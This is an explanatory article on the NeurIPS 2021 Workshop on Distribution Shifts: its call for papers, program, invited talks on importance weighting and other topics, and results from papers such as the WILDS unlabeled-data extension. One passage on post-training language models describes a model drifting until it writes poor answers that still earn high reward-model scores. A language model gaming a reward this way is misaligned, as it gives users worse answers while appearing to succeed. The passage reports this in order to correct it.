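# The NeurIPS 2021 Workshop on Distribution Shifts (DistShift): Its Call, Talks and Papers

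## What was the workshop, and what did it ask researchers to submit?

The NeurIPS 2021 Workshop on Distribution Shifts (DistShift) took place on Monday 13 December 2021. It was part of the *Thirty-fifth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference held entirely online that year. The workshop was subtitled "Connecting Methods and Applications", and its organizers wanted to bring together researchers who design methods for distribution shift and experts who meet such shifts in medicine, conservation and other fields.

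A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. On the workshop's website, *Connecting Methods and Applications* (2021), the organizers gave the example of a model that fails on patients from a different hospital. A model trained to find tumors in one hospital's tissue slides may do well on new slides from that hospital but miss tumors in slides from another. The second hospital may use different stains and a different scanner, which make the same kind of tumor look a little different.

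Nine researchers organized the NeurIPS 2021 workshop and signed the email inviting papers: Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford University, Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich, Hongseok Namkoong of Columbia University, Jiashi Feng of the National University of Singapore, Kate Saenko of Boston University, Sarah Bird of Microsoft, and Sergey Levine of UC Berkeley. None listed a hospital or conservation body, so experts from those organizations could take part only as speakers, panelists and authors. Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues (2021) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* that they had accepted 60 of 131 proposals, including this one under the provisional title "Distribution Shifts in Real-World Applications".

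The organizers justified the workshop in their abstract for NeurIPS (2021) by arguing that machine learning researchers had mostly studied synthetic shifts, which experimenters create, for instance, by recoloring images of handwritten digits. They added that a model robust to one kind of shift is not necessarily robust to another. Four of them had already gathered evidence for this in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications. *WILDS* cited models that were robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset, and a method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced performance on satellite images. If robustness does not carry over, good results on recolored digits are weak evidence that a model will work in a new hospital.

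### Kinds of distribution shift

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give a compact formal definition. A model has to predict a label $Y$ from an input $X$. The training data come from a source domain $s$ and the data in use from a target domain $t$, where a domain is a group of data from one origin, such as one hospital or one camera. There is a distribution shift if inputs and labels occur together with different probabilities in the two domains:

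$$P_s(X, Y) \neq P_t(X, Y)$$

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, so $P_s(X) \neq P_t(X)$. The relation between input and correct label stays the same, so $P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$. For example, a second hospital may see many more elderly patients, but the correct diagnosis for any given scan is still the same.

Under subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. A model might learn to recognize faces mostly from photographs of light-skinned people and then be used in a city where most people have darker skin. Because high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group, researchers often judge models by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst.

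Domain generalization is the task of training a model on some domains so that it works well on domains absent from its training data. For example, a model might be trained to identify animals in photographs from one set of camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically, and then be used on photographs from new ones. In the task of domain adaptation, the developer also has some data from the target domain, usually without labels, and uses them to adjust the model. A conservation group might collect a week of unlabeled photographs from the new cameras for this purpose before relying on the model there.

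Koh and colleagues fit subpopulation shift and domain generalization into one scheme. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution $P_d$ and a weight $q_d$:

$$P^{train} = \sum_d q_d^{train} P_d, \qquad P^{test} = \sum_d q_d^{test} P_d$$

In domain generalization, the training and test data share no domains, and the usual aim is a low average error. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training but in different proportions, and the usual aim is a low error on the worst domain. Real problems can combine the two. In one satellite dataset in WILDS, the test images come from later years than the training images, but the same world regions appear in both.

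AI safety researchers treat distribution shift as a safety problem largely because a model can fail under it without any outward sign. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five practical research problems about accidents. They described speech recognition systems that are trained on clean recordings and do very badly on noisy ones, but often assign high confidence to their wrong answers. The same worry made them wary of methods that assume covariate shift, because a developer can't test that assumption without labels from the target distribution.

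### The call for papers

The organizers invited four kinds of work: examples of shifts in real applications, methods for making models more robust, empirical or theoretical studies that characterize shifts, and benchmarks and evaluations. They said they preferred work on naturally occurring shifts in all four categories.

The most unusual part of the call was its invitation to submit examples of distribution shifts. Researchers could simply describe a shift and its effects on a model; it was "not at all necessary to propose a solution that is algorithmically novel". The organizers of another NeurIPS workshop held the same day complained that the field's incentives push researchers to "beat the state of the art" and leave out negative results. A hospital statistician who has worked out why a model fails at a second site, but has no remedy, would struggle to publish under those incentives.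 That person could submit the finding to DistShift, where people who design methods could learn about problems they might otherwise never see.

In *Connecting Methods and Applications*, the organizers named six areas where shifts had substantially degraded models' performance: biomedicine, wildlife conservation, sustainable development, robotics, education, and criminal justice. They especially welcomed work from areas that machine learning researchers seldom discuss, such as education, sustainable development, and conservation. Remote sensing is on neither list, but it came to the workshop through satellite datasets, such as the two in WILDS on land use and poverty mapping.

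The organizers invited a wide range of methods, including uncertainty estimation (judging how far to trust each prediction), causal inference (separating the causes of an outcome from what merely correlates with it) and active data collection (choosing which new data to gather). They welcomed both methods that work across many shifts and specialized ones that use knowledge of a particular shift, such as how slide stains vary between laboratories. They encouraged authors to evaluate methods on real shifts but did not require it, so methods with only synthetic tests were still eligible.

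The part on characterization consisted mostly of open questions about which empirical trends different shifts show, what frameworks would describe their differences, and which theoretical settings capture something useful about real cases. These questions bear on the organizers' central complaint, because without some account of how shifts differ, nobody can predict whether a method that works on one shift will work on another.

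On benchmarks, the organizers asked above all for work on subpopulation shift, which they considered underrepresented. They also wanted evaluation to go beyond the standard practice of splitting a dataset once into training and test sets. They suggested two situations that this practice leaves out: data streams that keep changing, and feedback loops between models and data. For instance, a model that directs police patrols affects where officers record crimes, and so affects the data for its next version, which a fixed test set cannot represent.

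### Submission rules and mentoring

Authors had until 8 October 2021 to submit and were to hear back on 23 October. The NeurIPS (2021) submission rules set a limit of four pages, including figures and tables, with unlimited extra pages for references and for supplementary material, which reviewers were free to skip. Final versions could run to five pages. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names. Only accepted papers became public.

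The workshop had no official proceedings, so researchers could present a result there and still publish it at a conference or in a journal. The organizers welcomed ongoing work and also took papers under review elsewhere, including at ICLR 2022, another large machine learning conference. Papers already accepted elsewhere could be submitted if they were recent work from fields such as statistics, computer vision or language processing, but not if they came from ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR or similar venues.

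Authors with at most one earlier paper in machine learning conference proceedings could ask for a mentor with experience equivalent to two or more such papers. Mentors who were to comment before the 8 October deadline had to do so by 3 October, and the organizers encouraged each pair to discuss careers as well as the draft. Authors could take part whether or not the workshop accepted their paper. An ecologist or education researcher who had never published at such conferences would have qualified, as would a first-year student in a machine learning group.

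### The day's program

The NeurIPS timetable ran from nine in the morning to six in the evening, Pacific Time.

| Time | Session | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Opening remarks | Shiori Sagawa |
| 9:10–10:25 | Three invited talks | Ernest Mwebaze, Suchi Saria, Aleksander Mądry |
| 10:30–11:00 | Discussion | The same three speakers |
| 11:00–11:50 | Two invited talks | Elizabeth Tipton, Jonas Peters |
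| 11:50–12:10 | Discussion | Tipton and Peters |
| 12:20–1:00 | Four spotlights | Authors of accepted papers |
| 1:00–3:00 | Poster session | Authors of accepted papers |
| 3:00–3:45 | Break | |
| 3:50–4:40 | Two invited talks | Masashi Sugiyama, Chelsea Finn |
| 4:40–5:00 | Discussion | Sugiyama and Finn |
| 5:00–6:00 | Closing panel on future directions | Tatsunori Hashimoto, Jamie Morgenstern, Judy Hoffman, Andrew Beck |

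The seven invited talks lasted 25 minutes each. The workshop was meant for conversation, and discussions and the closing panel took up a generous 130 minutes in total. Goldenberg and colleagues had named too little discussion time as a common fault in workshop proposals.

The four spotlights were ten-minute talks on accepted papers. They covered detecting diabetic eye disease, graph data, experiments that adapt as results come in, and importance weighting, which weights each training example by how common it is in the target data relative to the source data. All four papers also had posters, out of 85 in total. The organizers held the poster session in three rooms in Gather.Town, an online meeting space where visitors move around a map and talk to whoever is nearby.

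### The 2022 and 2023 editions

The workshop returned twice, both times in person in New Orleans. The second edition, on 3 December 2022, kept the subtitle and almost all of the wording of the first call, according to its website for NeurIPS (2022), and it accepted 96 papers. The invited talks on the NeurIPS (2022) timetable included three applied talks, on the Earth system, errors in automatic speech recognition and mapping city trees. Finn, Peters and Sugiyama, all speakers in 2021, had become organizers, according to the emailed call for NeurIPS (2022). The NeurIPS (2022) submission rules no longer mentioned the mentoring program.

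The third edition, on 15 December 2023, had a new theme and a new subtitle, "New Frontiers with Foundation Models". Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. On the website for NeurIPS (2023), the organizers explained that such models, after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), held the best results on several WILDS datasets, although substantial gaps remained between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. They asked about four matters:

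- which features of foundation models, such as their size or the diversity of their training data, account for their robustness;
- how the mismatch between general training data and a specialized task affects results;
- how to adapt a model without losing robustness, since fine-tuning can take some of it away;
- what distribution shift means for models that generate text or images.

Papers on models other than foundation models were still eligible under the call that Sugiyama (2023) circulated in *NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Distribution Shifts*. The website also repeated the six application areas of 2021. The organizers had earlier been "especially interested" in shifts that arise naturally in applications, but they now used that phrase for work on foundation models. They also dropped the separate invitation to describe a shift without proposing a new algorithm.

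## What did the invited speakers and panels address?

Only one of the seven invited talks, on AI for social good, had a field of application in its title, though Suchi Saria, who spoke on dataset shifts, works on computing for health care. The other five talks had titles about methods. Masashi Sugiyama, of the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, left the fullest written record. His slides, *Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021), cover two decades of work on importance weighting, a way to train a model on one distribution so that it does well on another. That month he and four co-authors also released a long article, *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

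### Importance weighting

Standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. If the source and target distributions match, more data will bring the model closer to the best one of its type. Lu and colleagues explain that this guarantee can fail under covariate shift when the model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere. Suppose the right dose of a drug follows a curve as patients age, but the model can only draw straight lines. If most of the training patients are young, the model will find the line that best fits the young, which may be far off for the old even if more young patients are added.

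Importance weighting changes how much each training example counts. The weight of an input $x$ is the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{target}(x)}{p_{source}(x)}$$

The developer then minimizes the weighted loss over the $n$ training examples, where $f$ is the model and $\ell$ the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

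This works because multiplying by $w(x)$ replaces the source probability with the target probability, so on average the weighted loss on source data equals the ordinary loss on target data.

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%, but each will make up half of the cases in use. Examples from A get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and examples from B get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Among 1,000 training examples, the 900 from A count as 500, and so do the 100 from B. If a model is wrong on 5% of A and 30% of B, its unweighted training error is 7.5%. Its weighted error is 17.5%, which is the error it will have in use.

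### Estimating and taming the weights

Developers seldom know these probabilities, especially when the inputs are images. They could estimate the two distributions separately and divide one by the other, but small errors in the denominator can badly distort the result. If an input's source probability is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, its weight is half the correct value. Sugiyama recommended estimating the ratio directly, citing the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem as a step toward the problem of interest. The ratio is easier to learn because it can be calculated from the two distributions, but they cannot be recovered from the ratio alone.

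One direct method, which Sugiyama and two colleagues published in 2009, fits a function $g(x)$ to the ratio by least squares. The squared error contains the unknown ratio, but expanding it gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{source}[g(x)^2] - E_{target}[g(x)] + \text{constant}$$

where $E$ stands for an average. The unknown ratio is now only in the constant, which doesn't affect the fit. Both averages need only unlabeled inputs, so a developer would need scans from the new hospital but no diagnoses.

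Even with perfect weights, a few odd cases can change the model a great deal. In the example above, 100 people from group B have as much influence as 900 from group A. By a common formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, the 1,000 weighted examples are worth only about 360 equally weighted ones. Weighted training therefore has little bias, because it optimizes for the right population, but its results vary heavily with which examples happened to be in the sample. Standard training has lower variance and more bias.

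Sugiyama described two compromises. Flattened weights are the ordinary weights raised to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives standard training and 1 gives full weighting. Relative weights replace the denominator with a mixture of the two distributions:

$$w_\eta(x) = \frac{p_{target}(x)}{\eta\, p_{target}(x) + (1-\eta)\, p_{source}(x)}$$

A relative weight cannot exceed $1/\eta$, which makes it easier to estimate. Flattening lacks this advantage, because raising a bad estimate of the ratio to a power still gives a bad estimate. The choices give the following results for the two groups above.

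| Group | Share in training | Share in use | Full weight | Flattened, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Relative, $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |

### Learning the weights and the model together

All these methods work in two steps: estimate the weights, then train the model with them. Any error in the first step carries over into the second. The newer methods in Sugiyama's talk merge the steps. One starts from an upper bound on the target error $R(f)$, in which $m$ is the largest possible loss:

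$$\tfrac{1}{2}R(f)^2 \le \big(E_{source}[g(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]\big)^2 + m^2\,E_{source}\big[(g(x)-w(x))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the weighted training loss and the second is the error in the weights. Two-step methods minimize the second term and then the first, which need not give the smallest sum. The one-step method minimizes both together, so it can use slightly worse weights if they lead to a much better model.

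Lu and colleagues tested this on small images of clothing, rotating the training and test images by angles from different distributions. Under the largest shift, standard training reached 60.1% accuracy, flattened weights 65.7%, relative weights 66.7% and the one-step method 69.2%. The results were less impressive on four datasets with natural shifts, the kind the workshop's organizers cared about most. The one-step method cut the error by 24% on data about Parkinson's disease, where the patients' age ranges differed, but by only 1% on data about cars from different places of origin, where flattened and relative weights both raised the error by 8%.

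In deep learning, estimating the weights and training the network also depend on each other. Estimating weights for raw images is about as hard as classifying them, so it helps to have a trained network extract useful features first, but training that network requires the weights. Dynamic importance weighting alternates between the two steps in every mini-batch, the small set of examples used for each update of the network. It computes the network's current losses on some training examples and some target examples, picks weights that make the two sets of losses match, and then updates the network. The method doesn't assume covariate shift, but it does need a small set of labeled target data.

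If a group never occurs in the source data, no choice of weights can make up for its absence, because there are no examples of it to weight. A conservation group with no photographs of leopards, for example, can't solve the problem by weighting its photographs of lions. In later slides, Sugiyama stated the general condition that the training domain must cover the test domain. In 2021, he suggested looking for a causal mechanism that stays the same in both domains instead of weighting.

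### Do weights matter in networks that fit all their training data?

One of the workshop's four spotlights, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021), addressed a more basic problem with importance weighting. Modern networks are often so large that they classify every training example correctly, which researchers call interpolating the data. Byrd and Lipton (2018) had found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that importance weights had little or no effect on such networks without regularization (techniques that limit how closely a model fits its data). Wang, Chatterji and colleagues traced this failure to the loss function and proposed a different one.

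Their explanation starts with a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. When such a line exists, training with the usual cross-entropy loss eventually leads to the line with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side. Giving a point a weight of 5 is the same as including five copies of it, and extra copies don't move the widest-margin line, so the weights don't affect which line training eventually reaches.

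The reason is the tail of the loss, meaning how the loss shrinks as an example moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. Cross-entropy shrinks roughly like $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the example's margin. Since $5e^{-z} = e^{-(z - 1.6)}$, a weight of 5 has the same effect as subtracting about 1.6 from the margin. Margins keep growing during training, and 1.6 is negligible next to a margin of several hundred. Wang and colleagues replaced this tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/z$. A weight of 5 then gives $5/z = 1/(z/5)$, which has the same effect as dividing the margin by 5, and that matters however large the margin gets.

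For a simplified problem with one common and one rare class, they also proved that the new loss works best with weights far larger than the standard ones. If the common class is $\tau$ times as frequent, the rare class needs about $\tau^3$ times the common one's weight, instead of the standard $\tau$ times. At a ratio of nine to one, the rare class would get 729 times the weight instead of 9. With such weights, the error falls to zero as the data grow, provided the classes are far enough apart. The error of the widest-margin line can remain at least one in eight.

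They then trained real networks until the networks fit all their training data. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test. The other was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Men and women with each hair color made up four groups. The smallest group had 33 training photographs, and the test set had 180 photographs from each group. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. The larger weights are the standard ones raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces.

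| Loss | Weights | Cats and dogs | Hair color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Standard | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy | Larger | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Polynomial tail | None | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial tail | Standard | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial tail | Larger | 63.0% | 82.7% |

Weights clearly matter again with the new loss, but it is less clear whether a developer should adopt it. On cats and dogs, the new loss with standard weights did no better than unweighted cross-entropy. Stopping training before the network fits all the training data also restores much of the weights' effect. On hair color, weighted cross-entropy with early stopping reached 84.9%, more than any network in the table.

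Wang and colleagues achieved even higher worst-group accuracy with a cruder remedy, discarding photographs until all four groups were the same size. This reached 72.1%, though the figure varied a lot between runs, compared with 53.3% for their own loss after careful tuning. The strongest part of their result is its explanation of why weights fail.

### Importance weighting in language models

Five years later, in his 2026 ICLR talk *Importance Weighting for Adaptive Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Sugiyama turned to the post-training of large language models, in which developers teach a model already trained on a large amount of text to give answers people prefer. He also covered shifts that unfold over time, a main topic of his earlier slides for *Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Sugiyama, 2024).

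A paper he co-authored, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains where the shift comes from. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers from an early version of the language model. A reward model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to write answers that get high rewards. As the language model changes, its answers become unlike those in the comparisons. The reward model is less accurate on these new answers, so the language model can end up writing poor answers that get high rewards.

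The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model is more likely to write. Nobody has to estimate the ratio here, because a language model gives the probability of any answer it might write. But an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the ratios can become enormous. Sugiyama and his co-authors therefore used both compromises from his 2021 talk, with a flattening power of 0.001, which reduces a ratio of a million to about 1.01.

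The method was tested on summarizing posts, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The reward model rated summaries by a small model, Pythia 1B, above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard post-training and 73.6% with the new method. For the somewhat larger Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the figures were 80.5% and 89.6%.

The weights probably account for only part of the improvement. Standard post-training penalizes a language model for moving too far from its original version, while the new method measures that distance from a more recent version. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

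*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which Sugiyama also co-authored, addresses a shift that occurs after training, when users start to ask different things or want different answers. It adds weights to direct preference optimization, a method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The weights can account for changes in the prompts, the answers and the preferences at once.

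### The other six talks

Ernest Mwebaze spoke on *Distribution Shifts in AI for Social Good* (Mwebaze, 2021). Mwebaze co-founded the AI lab at Makerere University in Uganda, worked with the United Nations' Pulse Lab in Kampala and with Google AI in Accra, and is a founding director of the nonprofit Sunbird AI. Developers in such settings can face a distribution shift as soon as they adopt a model trained on data from another country.

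In *Dataset Shifts* (Saria, 2021), Suchi Saria, of Johns Hopkins University and Bayesian Health, looked back on eight years of going "from practice to theory to policy". Her policy work included *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* on what clinicians should do about shifts. In the letter's supplement, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues sorted the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to data software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A system for diagnosing cataracts fell from over 98% accuracy in a pilot to under 89% in a trial at several hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues advised hospitals to set up a committee to oversee such models, to run each new model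 silently before showing its output to clinicians, and to give frontline staff a way to report suspected shifts.

Aleksander Mądry of MIT gave a talk titled *ML Model Debugging: A Data Perspective* (Madry, 2021). Debugging a model through its data means looking for the cause of an error in the training examples. If a model fails to recognize cows on a beach, for instance, the reason may be that nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass.

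Elizabeth Tipton of Northwestern University discussed how to prepare for distribution shifts before collecting any data, in *Increasing Robustness to Distribution Shifts by Improving Design* (Tipton). For example, researchers who plan to apply their results to every school in a state could recruit rural and urban schools in the right proportions. They would then need less weighting afterwards, and no group would be missing entirely.

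Jonas Peters of the University of Copenhagen spoke on *Statistical Testing under Distribution Shifts* (Peters, 2021), the problem of testing a hypothesis about a target distribution with data from a source distribution. In his approach, the researcher draws a smaller sample from the source data, picking each observation with a probability proportional to its importance weight. The new sample behaves like data from the target, so the researcher can apply any existing test to it. The mathematical guarantee requires the new sample's size to grow more slowly than the square root of the original's, which makes the chance of drawing the same observation twice shrink to zero. The new sample must therefore be much smaller than the original, since the square root of 10,000 is only 100. The approach also assumes that the researcher knows how the two distributions differ or can estimate the difference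 well.

Chelsea Finn of Stanford spoke on *Robustness through the Lens of Invariance* (Finn, 2021). A model is invariant to a factor if changing that factor does not change the prediction. For example, a tumor detector should be invariant to the brand of the scanner. Finn co-authored Correct-N-Contrast, a method that aims for this kind of invariance. *Malign Overfitting*, which later appeared at ICLR, proves that interpolation (fitting all the training data) can conflict with invariance even in very simple settings. In another talk, *Principles for Tackling Distribution Shift*, Finn proposed three broader strategies: pessimism, adapting to a new user or domain with unlabeled data, and anticipating shifts that other agents will cause.

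### The discussions and the closing panel

The closing panel, *Future directions for tackling distribution shifts* (Hashimoto, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021), consisted of Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, a co-author of the spotlight on interpolating classifiers; Jamie Morgenstern of the University of Washington; Judy Hoffman of Georgia Tech; and Andrew Beck of PathAI, a company that applies AI to tissue slides. The NeurIPS pages for this panel and for the speakers' three discussions have no transcripts or other written record of what the participants argued.

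## What did the papers show about shifts in real applications?

Of the 85 papers in the NeurIPS listing, only 13 named a field of application in their titles.

| Field | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 4 | Diabetic eye disease, patient records, cancer slides, drug discovery |
| Industry and commerce | 4 | Tire design, manufacturing, turbine-type machinery, airline customers |
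| Traffic and motion | 2 | Vehicles' intentions, motion forecasting |
| Robotics | 1 | Kitchen tasks |
| Other | 2 | Facial analysis, reviews |

Most of the other titles name a method or a general problem. No title mentions conservation, education or criminal justice, which the call had listed. The titles somewhat understate the range of applications, because two papers on the WILDS benchmark used wildlife photographs and satellite images.

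### Can unlabeled data help?

Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS from ten datasets on which models trained in the standard way do much worse out of distribution. Besides wildlife, tumors and land use, the datasets cover poverty, wheat, molecules, genetic changes in cells, online comments, product reviews and computer code. The first release had only labeled data, which are expensive. For example, a pathologist has to mark tumors by hand, while unmarked slides are plentiful.

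In the workshop paper *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They left out the code dataset because the labels for code completion come from the code itself, and the cell dataset because unlabeled images are not typically available for that task.

Each domain has one of four roles. Source domains supply labeled training data. Developers use labels from validation domains only to choose settings, and labels from target domains for the final test. Extra domains have no labels. Unlabeled examples can come from any of the four types, depending on what a developer could realistically obtain. For example, someone building a wheat detector might have labeled photographs from a few farms and unlabeled ones from those farms, from the farms where the detector will be used,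 and from dozens of others.

Three of the datasets show how much the situations differ:

- **Wildlife.** A model has to identify the animal in a camera-trap photograph, with 182 species to choose from. It trains on about 130,000 photographs from 243 cameras, and the test uses 48 other cameras. The update added 819,120 unlabeled photographs from 3,215 extra cameras, but none from the test cameras.
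- **Tumors.** A model has to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test. The update included about 600,000 unlabeled patches from the test hospital.
- **Satellite images.** A model has to recognize 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onward. The main score is its accuracy in the worst of five world regions. The update included 173,208 unlabeled images from the test years.

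### Three families of methods

Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with seven methods that use unlabeled data. Two of these, DANN and CORAL, are domain-invariant methods, which train a network to represent source and target examples in the same way. DANN trains a second network to predict which domain an example came from, and penalizes the main network when those predictions are accurate. CORAL penalizes differences between the two domains in the averages of the network's features and in how those features vary together.

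Self-training methods use a model to label the unlabeled examples, then train on those labels. Pseudo-Label produces new labels for every batch of examples. FixMatch labels a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student trains one model fully, uses it to label the examples, and then trains another model on those labels.

Self-supervised methods first train a network on a task that needs no labels, then fine-tune it on labeled source data. SwAV trains the network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster. Masked language modeling hides some of the words in a text and trains the network to fill them in.

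The comparison took more than 600 experiments. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method, including standard training, separately on each dataset. The table gives scores on the target domains. The wildlife score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications into one score for each species and then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Method | Wildlife (macro F1) | Satellite (worst region) | Tumors (accuracy) |
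|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unaltered images | 30.6 | 33.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard, with altered images | 32.2 | 34.8% | 82.0% |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1% | 77.9% |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6% | 68.4% |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 33.7% | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3% | 91.4% |

The only clear successes were Noisy Student and SwAV on the tumor and satellite images. On tumor images from new hospitals, SwAV scored close to the 92.3% it reached on new patches from the training hospitals. The satellite gain was much smaller, and Noisy Student remained below the 61.3% it scored on images from the training years. Tumor scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about seven points for standard training, so the smaller differences between them mean little.

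No method clearly beat standard training on the other five datasets, and some did much worse. On the molecule dataset, DANN reduced average precision from 28.3% to 20.4%.

Faulty code is an unlikely explanation. Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on a popular test in which a model learns from photographs and then has to recognize sketches, and all of them except CORAL beat standard training. This strongly supports the organizers' complaint that success on the field's usual tests is a poor predictor of success on natural shifts.

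### Why most of the methods failed

Sagawa and colleagues put much of the blame on data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each example. The successful methods depend heavily on it. It suits tissue slides well because changing the colors imitates the different stains hospitals use, and this alone raised the accuracy of standard training from 70.8% to 82.0%. But there is no equally good way to alter a molecule or a sentence without changing its meaning, and cropping a photograph of a wheat field can cut out the wheat heads the model is supposed to find.

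Timing may explain why Noisy Student succeeded where FixMatch failed. FixMatch trains from the start on labels it predicts itself, when many of them are wrong, while Noisy Student uses predicted labels only after its first model is fully trained. For wildlife, the likely problem is that the unlabeled photographs came from neither the training cameras nor the test cameras. Earlier successes with these methods often used unlabeled data much more similar to the labeled data.

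The task in the poverty dataset is to predict a number, an index of wealth, while self-training methods are mostly designed to choose between categories. This mismatch can't fully explain the weak results, because SwAV, whose first stage doesn't depend on the final task, did no better. On the text datasets, the language model had already trained on material resembling online comments and reviews, so more text of that kind added little.

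These methods were also hard to tune, because they have more settings than standard training and developers have no labeled target data for choosing those settings.

The unlabeled photographs contained useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues gave standard training the true labels for the extra wildlife photographs, its score rose from 32.2 to 44.0, even though the training data still included no photographs from the test cameras. A conservation group with a limited budget might do better to label photographs from more cameras than to try a more sophisticated algorithm. The same experiment on satellite images raised worst-region accuracy to 58.7%, but there the added labels came from the test years, which removed most of the shift.

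These scores date from 2021, and by 2023 fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several of the datasets.

### How much of a WILDS score is tuning?

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, showed that ordinary tuning could produce gains as large as those of Fish, a method designed for distribution shift. On the satellite images, their first run of standard training reached 31.4% accuracy in the worst region. Using 20 images per update instead of 64 raised this to 34.4%, and a higher learning rate and more frequent checks on progress brought it to 34.8%. The published score for Fish was 34.6%.

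This shows that Fish's lead over the original WILDS baseline of 32.3% was weak evidence in its favor. Fish might still be useful, since more tuning might have improved it too. Noisy Student's 37.8% is stronger evidence, because Sagawa and colleagues compared it with a version of standard training that also scored 34.8%.

Irie and colleagues found that validation scores were not a reliable guide for choosing a model on the wildlife data. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the validation cameras. Versions picked for accuracy reached 66.6% on those cameras, compared with 64.1% for versions picked for macro F1. On the test cameras, the order was reversed, with 68.6% for versions picked for accuracy and 69.0% for those picked for macro F1. The validation cameras differ from both the training and test cameras, so improvement on the validation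 cameras may not carry over to the test cameras.

They also counted the species at each camera and found that half of the cameras had photographed fewer than five species, and none more than 24. If a camera photographs almost nothing but zebras, a method that removes all information about the camera from a network's features may also remove some information about zebras. Irie and colleagues left open whether this explains the poor record of domain-invariant methods on the wildlife data.

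### Diagnosing eye disease in another country

A medical model that can identify its likely errors can pass those cases to a doctor. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), one of the four spotlights, tested whether this safeguard still works under a distribution shift. The models used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gave a measure of uncertainty with each diagnosis. The researchers removed the most uncertain cases, as if referring them to a doctor, and scored each model on the rest.

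In the first test, models trained on 33,545 images showing at most moderate disease did surprisingly well on 3,524 images of severe disease. MC dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. With this method, accuracy reached 100% once doctors took about half of the cases. An ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more of the cases to reach the same accuracy.

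The second test was less reassuring. The models trained on 35,126 images from the United States and were tested on 2,929 from India, where the patients and cameras were different. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Images | Share referred | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Mean-field variational inference |
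|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 87.4% | 91.4% | 83.3% |
| United States | 70% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 88.2% |
| India | None | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| India | 50% | 80.1% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
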